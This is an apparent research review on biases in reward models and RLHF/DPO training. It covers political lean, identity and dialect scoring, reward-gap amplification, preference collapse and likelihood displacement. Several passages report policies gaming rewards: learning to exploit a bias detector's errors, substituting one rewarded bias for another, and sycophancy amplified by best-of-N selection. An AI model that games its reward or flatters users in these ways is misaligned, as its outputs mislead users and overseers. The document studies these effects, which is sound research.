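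Fein and colleagues corrected some of these biases without retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, just before it computes the score. The researchers averaged these lists over answers with a feature, such as padding, and over otherwise similar answers without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction p that represents the feature. They then removed that direction from every answer:

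h_new = h − (p · h) p

The final layer computes the score from h_new, so it can no longer use that direction. This worked well for length and doubt. Ai2's model chose the padded correct answer 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, and its accuracy with concise answers barely changed. The average penalty for doubt nearly disappeared. After the length correction, the OpenAssistant model chose correct answers only about 46% of the time, padded or not, so its earlier success with padded answers had come from their length. The correction for answer order helped some models and not others. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell by less than a point.

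The method failed for sycophancy, because agreeing with the user is sometimes right. On one benchmark, the correction reduced how often Ai2's model went along with wrong suggestions only from 55% to 52%, but cut its acceptance of helpful ones from 78% to 20%. The researchers say no simple correction of this kind can remove the preference for particular writing styles either, because style is closely tied to content. They expect fairness to be similarly hard to isolate, though they did not test it. A direction for "mentions this group" might be easy to find, but removing it could also remove information the model needs to recognise abuse of that group.

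A correction can also cause a new problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes. The researchers call this reward bias substitution, because the model comes to rely on another feature when one no longer increases its reward.

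Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can miss substitution, where another bias takes the place of the corrected one, because the policy will go on to write different answers. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward to train or select answers from at least two language models and checking several features of the results. By the same reasoning, a developer who removes a penalty on one group's name would also need to check related words and other groups' names.

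### Political lean in reward models trained on facts

An earlier experiment found a bias with no obvious source in the training pairs. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used three existing reward models, all trained on ordinary preference data, to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Each pair covered one topic, such as whether the law should require paid family leave. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

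Ordinary preference data reflect many goals, so the researchers then trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets of facts and three sizes of the base model Pythia. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model again scored left-leaning statements higher, and larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was strong on labour unions and energy, but the models scored the right-leaning side higher on taxes and the death penalty.

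The researchers checked whether political content in the training data or the style of the statements could explain the lean. Political content made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and they removed what they found before training. Style might matter if, for instance, false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more negations. A simple model that used only short sequences of words reproduced the lean for one dataset, whose facts other language models had written, but not for the other three. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so differences in how well it expressed the two sides could also have affected the scores.

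Fulay and colleagues left the cause open. Yoon Kim, an MIT researcher who did not take part in the study, suggested in MIT News' *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias* that language models learn entangled representations, so training for one task can bring out unrelated biases. On this view, the base model already associated some political positions with truth, and training it to reward truth also raised the scores of those positions. The researchers did not test this idea by measuring the same associations in Pythia before the reward training.

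### What a reward model takes from its base model

Christian and colleagues looked for such a source in their 2026 study of inherited values. Before training their own reward models, they tested ten leading public ones, some built on Llama and others on Gemma. They gave the models 54 versions of a prompt asking for the best or worst thing in the world and had them score single words as answers. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".

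On the 27 positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words of agency higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words of communion higher. The pattern reversed on the 27 negative prompts. The differences were of medium size, about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The ten highest-scoring words included, on average, five of communion and none of agency in the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 of communion and 2.3 of agency in the Llama-based models.

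The public reward models differed in more than their base models, so the researchers also trained their own under identical settings. Some runs used Skywork's 77,000 preference pairs, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second, non-overlapping collection. In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. The choice of dataset made little difference, but only the runs with about 100,000 pairs largely closed the gap.

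The gap did not close in every model. The Qwen-based models still differed from the others at that point, and favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones did. Two public reward models from another team still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's training method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too. The number of pairs needed to override an inherited value therefore seems to depend on the base model and the training method.

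These results make it harder to separate imported bias from inherited bias. In the worked example, suppose that one base model can recognise 80% of hostile mentions and another 95%, and that neither penalises neutral mentions before training. Training on the same 1,000 pairs would give neutral mentions −0.59 points in the first model and −0.19 in the second. Both penalties count as imported, but switching from the first base model to the second would remove two-thirds of the larger one without changing the data.

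When a reward model is built on an instruction-tuned model, which has already been through its maker's post-training, the values it inherits might come from the pretraining text or from an earlier round of preference training. Christian and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma in their own training runs. The word probabilities of the pretrained versions already showed the split between agency and communion, so at least part of that split existed before post-training. For most other biases, nobody has checked whether the pretrained versions show them too.

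To learn how the preference data and the base model interact, researchers have to train several base models on several datasets and compare every combination. Christian and colleagues did this for agency and communion. To study bias against groups of people in a similar way, researchers could train each base model on the original pairs and on a version with ties added. If the penalty on neutral mentions shrank in every model but by different amounts, both the pairs and the base models would have contributed to the penalty.

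## How reward models score group names, stated identities and dialects

To test finished reward models for bias about people, some researchers scored a group's name alone as an answer, others added a statement such as "I am a woman" to an answer, and others rewrote answers in another dialect. The same group can lose points in one test and gain them in another, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers changed.

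### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

In 2025, Christian and colleagues studied ten open reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Six descend from Llama 3 models and four from Gemma 2. The researchers used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and computed each model's score for every possible one-token reply. There were about 128,000 tokens for a Llama-based model and 256,000 for a Gemma-based one, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. This method, called exhaustive token search, is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token replies.

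The lowest-scoring tokens differed between models. In a small Gemma-based model they were mostly slurs, profanity and words for violence, and in a Llama-based model from the same developer they were mostly fragments of code. Both lists also contained ordinary nouns for groups of people. "Homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of all the tokens in the Llama-based model, and "blacks" was near the bottom in the Gemma-based one. Each scored about 2.8 standard deviations below its model's average.

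Hostile writers may use these two nouns more than neutral writers do, which could account for part of the penalty. But the models also ranked the neutral phrase "Black people" far lower than people did. The researchers compared the two sets of rankings on about 7,500 items from EloEverything, a website where visitors see a pair of things, people or concepts from Wikipedia and pick the one they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million such choices from 12,515 users. "Black people" ranked 202.55 among the human voters and 6,591 on average among the models. Sexual subjects showed a similar gap, with "Human sexual activity" at 45 for people and 5,913 for the models.

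Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to give groups' names low scores because the names appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training answers. They compare this to hate-speech detectors, which often flag harmless text because it contains a word such as "Muslim". The penalty would then be spurious, like the penalty on neutral mentions in the earlier worked example. The researchers could not confirm this explanation because the makers of reward models document their training data poorly.

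Another of their results supports the explanation. If a low score meant that a model ranked a group as bad, the group's name should score well as an answer to a question about the worst thing ever. The researchers searched for two- or three-token answers that the small Gemma-based model scored very low, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to lower the score. "Jews" appeared in the low-scoring answers to both the greatest-thing and worst-thing questions, so the model seems to penalise naming the group whatever the question. The evidence is thin because the algorithm isn't certain to find the lowest scores and most of its results also contained meaningless code.

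The reward models also gave higher scores to more common words. This happened in all ten models when the researchers asked for the "best" thing, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which explains some of this. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect appeared in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect that it comes from the base models, which learned to predict common words. If so, a rarely mentioned group could get a low score partly because the reward model inherited a bias toward common words.

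In their 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues report that the choice of base model accounts for 27% of the variance in the differences between the ten models' token rankings. On positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Models from both families gave low scores to group names, but neither study measured how much of that penalty was already in the base models.

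The method has several limits. A one-word answer has no context, and a name that is a poor answer to "the greatest thing ever" may be acceptable in a sentence. The visitors to EloEverything chose to take part, do not represent any population, and saw pictures that the models did not. The models' rankings are also least reliable near the bottom, where their rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.08 for the 100 items that people rated lowest, compared with 0.19 for the 100 they rated highest. Most models placed "The Holocaust", which people ranked last, well above the bottom. The researchers did not train any language models with these reward models, so they could not say whether the penalties would change what a chat model writes.

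### Adding "I am a woman" to an answer

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, tested whole answers instead of single words. They put a short statement, such as "I am a woman" or "I am black", in front of an answer and checked whether the reward model's preference changed. They trained most of their reward models on a dataset of comments from Reddit advice forums, which labels the comment with more upvotes as preferred.

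They measured two effects. For the first, auto-influence, they gave the reward model two copies of one answer that differed only in the opening statement:

auto-influence = |w(p₁, p₂) − 0.5|

Here w(p₁, p₂) is the share of answers for which the copy with statement p₁ beats the copy with statement p₂. An unbiased model would choose each copy half the time, giving an auto-influence of zero. For the second effect, cross-influence, they used pairs in which one answer really was better:

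cross-influence = |acc(p₁, p₂) − acc(none, none)|

Here acc(p₁, p₂) is how often the model picks the better answer when that answer has statement p₁ and the worse one has p₂. The second term is the model's accuracy without any statements.

They built their main example, a reward model, on Llama 2 7B and trained it on the legal advice forum. It was 79% accurate without any statements.

| Statements compared | First wins when answers are identical | Accuracy with the first on the better answer | Accuracy with the first on the worse answer |
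|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman" and "I am a man" | 90.5% | 84.9% | 69.9% |
| "I am black" and "I am white" | 79.4% | 86.2% | 68.8% |
| "I am a woman" and no statement | 98.8% | 88.0% | 61.1% |
| "I am black" and no statement | 99.4% | 87.0% | 63.9% |
| "I am a man" and no statement | 93.0% | 80.7% | 75.4% |
| "I am white" and no statement | 90.6% | 79.9% | 74.3% |

Like Bharadwaj and colleagues' counts for jargon, the win rates don't show how large the preference is, but the accuracy figures show that the bonus was often large enough to outweigh a real difference in quality. Much of the bonus seems to come from including any personal statement, because even "I am a man" nearly always beat no statement. The comparisons between two statements are therefore better evidence of a preference between groups. Because the statement is part of the answer, it describes the person giving the advice,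 so these comparisons don't show how the model would score advice given to a woman.

The biases appear to come from the training data, because models that started with different preferences acquired similar ones from the same Reddit data. Before any preference training, Kumar and colleagues asked each base model which of two answers was better. Flan-T5-Large, for instance, preferred "white" to "hispanic", while Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training, the models they analysed consistently preferred "woman" to "man" and generally preferred "black" to the other racial labels.

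The preferences reversed when reward models were trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. These models preferred answers without any statement of identity and tended to favour "white" over "black". The replies in that dataset are machine-written, and the researchers suggest that a personal statement looks out of place in them. Together, these comparisons are good evidence that the preferences come from the training data. The researchers did not identify which Reddit comments led the models to favour women or Black people, and people who upvote on a public forum may have different habits from paid raters.

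### Training a reward model to ignore the statement

To remove the bias, Kumar and colleagues added three copies of every pair to the training data, putting randomly chosen statements in front of the two answers and keeping the original winner. The statements in these copies are unrelated to which answer won, so a model gains no accuracy by relying on them. Ties work on the same principle, but in these copies one answer is still better, so the model is also trained to judge content.

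The reward model trained this way treated the identity statements almost equally, and its accuracy changed much less when the researchers added them. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs was nearly as high as before. Training with the racial statements also made a model less sensitive to statements about gender, though training with the gender statements helped more. The researchers tested only short, explicit statements, so they did not show whether the method would help with names or other indirect clues.

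The model still markedly preferred answers with no statement. The researchers take this as a sign that it had learned to recognise irrelevant text. But the random statements would not have trained it to prefer answers without them, and a model that had learned to ignore them would score an answer the same with or without one.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) proposes changing the training objective instead of the data, by adding constraints that require the reward model to rank answers correctly about equally often for different demographic groups. The developer needs to know each example's group, either from annotations or from a classifier's predictions. Equal accuracy would not necessarily remove the bias Kumar and colleagues found, since a model could be equally accurate for two groups and still give answers a higher score for naming one of them.

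### African American Language

A reward model can also treat people differently because of how they write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 items from RewardBench, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and used existing software rules to translate all three parts into AAL. The question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The translation should preserve the meaning, so a reward model should score the same answer higher in both versions.

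All 17 reward models were less accurate on the African American Language (AAL) versions, by an average of 4 percentage points and a range of 1 to 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a reward model scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN when the text was in mainstream English, but scored the PIN answer higher when the text was in AAL. The researchers also found little AAL in the datasets used to train reward models, which may explain part of the drop.

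The models also scored mainstream English 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations higher than AAL when the content was the same. Even when the prompt was in AAL, every model scored the mainstream answer higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. A chat model trained on these rewards would learn to answer in mainstream English whichever dialect the user wrote in. Not every AAL speaker would object to this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

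Some of these gaps may come from the translation. The linguistics students who checked the rules for spelling out AAL pronunciation rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. A reward model might give lower scores to any text with unusual spelling. When the researchers used 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, most of them from Twitter, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no significant difference. These results aren't conclusive either, because the texts had no prompts and were unlike the answers reward models normally score. Comparisons written by AAL speakers, with prompts and competing answers, would be a better test.

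*The Dialect Tax* (2026) also found mixed results. Eight of the ten reward models it tested scored paired texts in the two dialects differently on average, but every model preferred one dialect for some tasks and the other dialect for others. For the Allen Institute's reward models, the average preference reversed depending on the starting model. The average gap was +0.41 with a base Llama 8B model and −0.19 with the instruction-tuned version.

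### Whose opinions score highest

Reward models can favour a group's opinions without any reference to the group. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center and recorded the score for each option. Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to one:

share of option c = e^(score of c) / (sum of e^(score) over all options)

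The next step was to compare these shares with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. For options on a scale, disagreement was measured by how far one would have to move the shares along the scale to turn one set of answers into the other. Alignment would be 0 if a reward model put its entire share on the first option and everyone in a group chose the last, and 1 if the two sets of answers were identical.

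How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on which model was tested. In a similar test on another dataset, the best model's alignment with all respondents was 0.93 and the worst model's was 0.73. But the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. The order was most consistent for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and much less consistent for ethnic groups (0.30).

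Reward models could produce this ordering without favoring Southern opinions. A model that scores all the options about equally will produce nearly equal shares, which are closest to the answers of whichever groups are most divided. The result is also compatible with the left-leaning scores that Fulay and colleagues found, because their statements were all political, while Elle's questions also covered subjects such as science and personal relationships. Elle collected most of the data in late 2024, and newer reward models may differ.

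Elle also tested reward models for stereotyping, and the results varied between models. In one dataset, each question had a stereotyped answer, a non-stereotyped answer and an "unknown" option. Two reward models tended to prefer the stereotyped answer, and two others tended to prefer "unknown". On a second dataset, Ultra RM preferred stereotyped sentences for every type of group tested, while three other models had no clear preference. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group did not reliably bring its scores closer to that group's opinions.

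### Transgender and nonbinary identities

In an earlier study, *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (first released in 2024), Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues (2025) looked for bias in models trained with DPO instead of a reward model. They first reviewed the documentation of 15 leading chat models. The developers mostly tested for bias between men and women, and only Anthropic's documents for its Claude models described a bias test on preference data.

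The researchers then tested two Pythia and two Llama models at several stages of training. They had each model continue prompts such as "Alex came out as genderfluid and" and used a classifier to count the continuations that portrayed the person negatively. The table gives the percentage of negative continuations for transgender and nonbinary identities minus the percentage for binary ones.

| Model | Base model | DPO only | SFT only | SFT, then DPO |
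|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 8.0 | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 9.5 | 12.3 | 13.1 |

All four base models already had a gap, so part of the bias comes from pretraining. In Llama 13B, most of the increase happened during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and DPO then added less than a point. In Llama 7B and Pythia 6.9B, DPO added about three points after SFT. DPO without SFT narrowed the gap in both Pythia models but more than doubled it in Llama 13B. Ovalle and colleagues suspect that SFT contributes because it uses only the preferred answers. Some of those answers contain insults or debates about transgender people, and without the rejected answer the model can't learn what made the preferred one better.

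The researchers measured what DPO itself had rewarded by using its implicit reward, which is higher for text that training has made more likely. They scored 15,600 pairs of stigmatising sentences. Both sentences in a pair made the same claim, for example that a group is unfit for professional work, but one was about a transgender or nonbinary group and the other was about a binary group. The sentence about the transgender or nonbinary group had the higher reward in 50.7% to 91.5% of pairs, depending on the model, and every figure except the lowest was significantly above chance.

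Because every sentence in this test was hostile, the result doesn't show whether DPO made stigma against these groups more likely or made their names more likely in any sentence. A test with neutral and complimentary sentences would distinguish the two. The first experiment suggests that increased stigma explains at least part of the result for some models, because their negative continuations increased too.

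### Why the same group can gain and lose points

In Christian and colleagues' ranking, "Black people" is near the bottom, yet "I am black" adds points to legal advice in Kumar and colleagues' reward model. These results are compatible because the first test measures how well a group's name scores as a complete answer, while the second measures whether an answer scores higher when its writer claims to belong to the group. A model could penalise the name because it often appears in abusive text, and still reward the personal statement because it resembles the start of a popular forum comment. Neither score is therefore evidence of contempt or favour towards the group.

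The training data may also explain some of the conflict. The legal advice model learned from one Reddit forum, and the models trained on the Helpful and Harmless dataset preferred "white" to "black" in the same test. Neither team ran the other's test on its own models, so the effects of the data can't be separated from those of the test.

*The Dialect Tax* separates single-token scores from full-text scores better, because it tests the same reward models on both. Tokens found only in the dialect texts scored 0.55 points higher on average than tokens found only in the standard English texts, but the same models preferred standard English in some of the full texts. A researcher who had scored only single tokens would have concluded that the models favour the dialect.

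Results also conflict when tests describe the user instead of the writer of the answer. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), three reward models scored the same answers to 127 questions with different descriptions of the person asking. Describing the user as distressed and vulnerable raised one model's scores the most and lowered another's the most. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that identical answers scored higher when the prompt indicated a white or male user, the opposite of the preference in the legal advice model.

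*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compares the average reward across groups that each have their own prompts, which avoids artificial changes. This is closer to ordinary use, but a gap in reward could also arise because the groups ask different questions or because some questions are harder to answer well.

A more informative test would put a group's name into both praise and criticism, and compare each sentence with the same sentence about another group. If the reward model gives both sentences lower scores when they name the first group, it has learned to penalize the name. If it scores the praise lower but the criticism higher, it has learned something much closer to prejudice.

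## How optimisation enlarges a small difference in reward

A biased score affects users only after a developer trains a language model on it. The size of the effect depends on the gap in reward between answers and on β, the weight of the KL penalty. Under the exact solution to the training objective, a gap of a tenth of a point can be negligible at one value of β and decisive at another.

### From a reward gap to a change in probability

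For a single prompt, the training objective is:

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sums run over every possible answer y, and the probabilities π(y) must add up to one. The standard derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out in a few lines, adds a multiplier λ to enforce that condition. It then sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

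r(y) − β · (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, log π(y) equals log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the solution:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. It disappears when we compare two answers whose rewards differ by d:

π(y₁) / π(y₂) = (π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)) · exp(d / β)

Training therefore multiplies the starting odds by exp(d/β). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude from this that linear differences in reward produce exponential differences in probability, and that two answers with the same reward keep their starting odds however small β is.

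In Juzek and Ward's rating experiment, participants chose the text richer in overused words 52.4% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference corresponds to a gap of ln(0.524 / 0.476), or 0.096 points, which can be used as the value of d. The table gives the result for a model that can write only a richer or a plainer version of a text.

| β | Factor on the odds | Richer version, if it starts at 1% | Richer version, if it starts at 50% |
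|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% | 72.3% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 6.5% | 87.2% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 55.2% | 99.2% |

These figures illustrate scale, not a real training run. Juzek and Ward's participants compared whole abstracts that differed in many words, so the 0.096-point difference applies to the whole text, not to "intricate" or "underscore". The 52.4% estimate is also uncertain, and the exponential magnifies the uncertainty. At β = 0.02, the factor is about 5 if the true figure is one standard error lower and about 3,000 if it is one standard error higher. Real training also usually stops well before reaching the exact solution.

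The small values of β in the table are realistic, though. *PrAg-PO* (2026) cites 0.04 as the original setting for GRPO in TRL, a software library for training language models, and treats it as a strong penalty. In its mathematics experiments, a penalty that strong made training break down later but also lowered accuracy considerably, so developers who want capable models have a reason to choose a small β or no penalty at all.

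Only the ratio of d to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. GRPO complicates this because it rescales the rewards for each prompt. Suppose half the answers in a group score 0.096 points more than the other half, and their rewards are otherwise equal. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the two halves score +1 and −1, just as they would if the gap were 9.6 points. In most groups the answers also differ in quality, which increases the standard deviation and shrinks the effect of a small bias, so the bias matters most when the answers are about equally good.

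### When training makes a trait more common

Answers that share a trait, such as a stereotype, do not all receive the same score. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how training changes the trait's overall frequency. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's answers that have the trait, and m₀ the same average over those that don't. Their result implies that training multiplies the odds of the trait by m₁/m₀. If β is large, the trait becomes more common when answers with it score higher on average, but if β is small, a few very high scores can matter more than the average.

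In a hypothetical example, every answer without a certain stereotype scores 0. Of the answers with it, 95% score −0.1 and 5% score +0.5, perhaps because they are also unusually vivid. Their average is −0.07, so the reward model penalises the stereotype on average. Training multiplies the odds of the stereotype by 0.94 at β = 1, but by 7.8 at β = 0.1. A developer who checked only the average scores would expect the stereotype to become rarer in both cases.

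Shapira and colleagues used sycophancy to test the simpler prediction, which is based on averages. For each of a set of factual questions to which the user had added a wrong belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then applied best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others. The researchers had divided the questions using scores for a different model's answers, so the gap seems to depend more on the question and the reward model than on one model's phrasing.

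Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would hold a trait at its starting level, which is to subtract β · ln(m₁/m₀) points from the reward of every answer that has the trait. In the invented case at β = 0.1, that is about 0.2 points. The method needs a reliable detector for the trait, and a policy in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not train a model with this correction.

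### Preference collapse

Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers that split raters 51% to 49%. An accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher, so the best policy never gives the second. The paper calls the virtual disappearance of a minority preference "preference collapse" and shows that it can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

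The KL penalty does not reliably prevent optimisation from enlarging a small difference in reward. The policy reproduces the raters' split only if β, the penalty's weight, is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer stories in which the surgeon is a man and 40% prefer a woman, which gives a reward gap of 0.41 points. If the starting model writes both equally often, the trained policy makes the surgeon a man 98.3% of the time at β = 0.1. If the starting model already writes a man 90% of the time, that share rises to 93.1% at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 0.1. A larger β reduces the effect of the reward but preserves more of the starting model's imbalance.

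Xiao and colleagues found such imbalances in Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B. When they sampled two answers to the same prompt and compared their probabilities, the starting model usually favoured one almost completely, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer texts are usually less likely. Their measurement may overstate how much variety of opinion is missing, because it compares exact wordings and two differently worded answers can express the same view.

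To correct this, they replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the ideal policy gives each answer with probability proportional to exp(r). Used alone, this term encouraged meaningless text, so they applied it only to answers that the starting model considered reasonably likely. The divergence between the trained policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT, where zero is a perfect match.

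A model shouldn't always match the split among its raters. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, a model should learn about it but shouldn't assert it in half its answers. Training that suppresses the less-preferred answer is useful for questions of fact. But in the surgeon example neither version is a mistake, so a 60% preference doesn't justify writing one of them almost every time.

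Researchers disagree about which part of the objective is responsible. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to the expected-reward term, which the KL penalty only opposes, while Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to the penalty's reference model. Both accounts are consistent with the exact solution, in which the effects of the reward gap and the starting odds multiply. GX-Chen and colleagues compensate for both factors by raising the reward for good answers that the starting model rarely gives, until the ideal policy gives all good answers equally often.

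A network that cannot represent the ideal policy exactly can make the problem worse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this case for rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid. When β is small, training favours any gain in validity over staying close to the starting model, and the policies with the highest validity tend to repeat a few safe answers.

Still, collapse is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, produce answers that are more varied than the target. It also cites evidence that raters favour answers that are already likely under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Where that holds, the reward favours the same conventional answers that the model was already likely to give.

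### How DPO can lower the probability of preferred answers

In theory, DPO has the same solution as reinforcement learning with a reward model, but in practice it trains on a limited set of pairs, and its loss depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Suppose that both answers start at 20%, and that training lowers the preferred answer to 10% and the rejected one to 1%. At β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58, even though the preferred answer is now half as likely as before. The 29 percentage points that the two answers lost have gone to answers that nobody compared.

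Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and showed that it can reverse the intended effect of training. They used DPO to train small and medium-sized models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that became more likely included "No", "Never" and "Maybe".

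The cause is that the model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and an update moves its internal state in the direction of the preferred word's list minus the rejected word's. If the two words are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remainder can point towards a third word with a different meaning. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues found that displacement was greatest for pairs with the most similar internal representations.

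They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In many pairs, both answers were similar refusals. The model's refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because training moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs whose answers were most similar prevented this, and worked better than adding a term that directly rewards the preferred answers.

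Later work has confirmed the effect and proposed other fixes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers falling in a small Pythia model trained on the Helpful and Harmless dataset, while probability concentrates on answers the model was already confident about. Its method limits this by controlling the size of the updates. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how training measures the distance from the starting model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several teams attribute the effect to pairs of similar answers, although they measure similarity differently. Its method trains separately on pairs with small margins.

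This complicates one remedy for bias against groups, which is to add pairs in which both answers mention a group but only one is hostile. If the two answers are very similar, DPO might lower the probability of both and raise that of something else, such as a refusal to discuss the group. Razin and colleagues did not test such pairs, and answers with similar wording can have different internal representations. A developer who used these pairs would need to check which answers had become more likely, as well as whether the loss had fallen.

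### An experiment with race and gender

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, by Demir, Shen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, is the most direct test of whether optimisation enlarges a bias about people. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is black or white, or female or male. A language model labelled each pair by whether that difference should affect the answer. It labelled 1,737 pairs as ones where the answer should stay the same, such as requests for cooking instructions, and 379 as ones where it should change, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. In the other 466, either approach was labelled reasonable.

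The researchers started from the four-billion-parameter base model Qwen3-4B-Base. To begin with as little bias as possible, they fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never referred to a person. They then trained it with GRPO to score well on a Skywork reward model, using only pairs in which race or gender was irrelevant. Each run used three-quarters of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. Runs lasted 1,000 steps, with 16 answers sampled per prompt and a β of only 0.001.

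The model became more biased as it became more helpful, which the researchers measured by its average reward on separate prompts that did not mention people. Its yes-or-no decisions in 70 scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan, came to depend more on the applicant's race and gender. It also did worse on questions where the right answer was to treat two groups equally. Three other language models judged its written answers and marked it down for changing the substance of its advice, assuming different levels of ability, changing its tone and adding unrequested comments about race or gender.

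The bias appears in the trained model's written answers. When asked how to help a "white grandma" choose a Medicare plan, the model gave general advice. For a "black grandma", it recommended culturally competent support and told the user to search for a "Black Medicare navigator". When asked to design an assignment on political data, it justified the version for a male student by its value for a technical career and the version for a female student by its room for creativity.

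Some of the evidence is weaker. The judges often gave identical marks, but mostly because nearly all the marks were high, and their agreement beyond chance was only fair (0.26, where 1 is perfect). Helpfulness was measured with the same reward model that training optimised, which may overstate how much the answers improved. BBQ, a multiple-choice bias test, showed no growth in bias, and every trained model was less biased than the starting model on the test's ambiguous questions.

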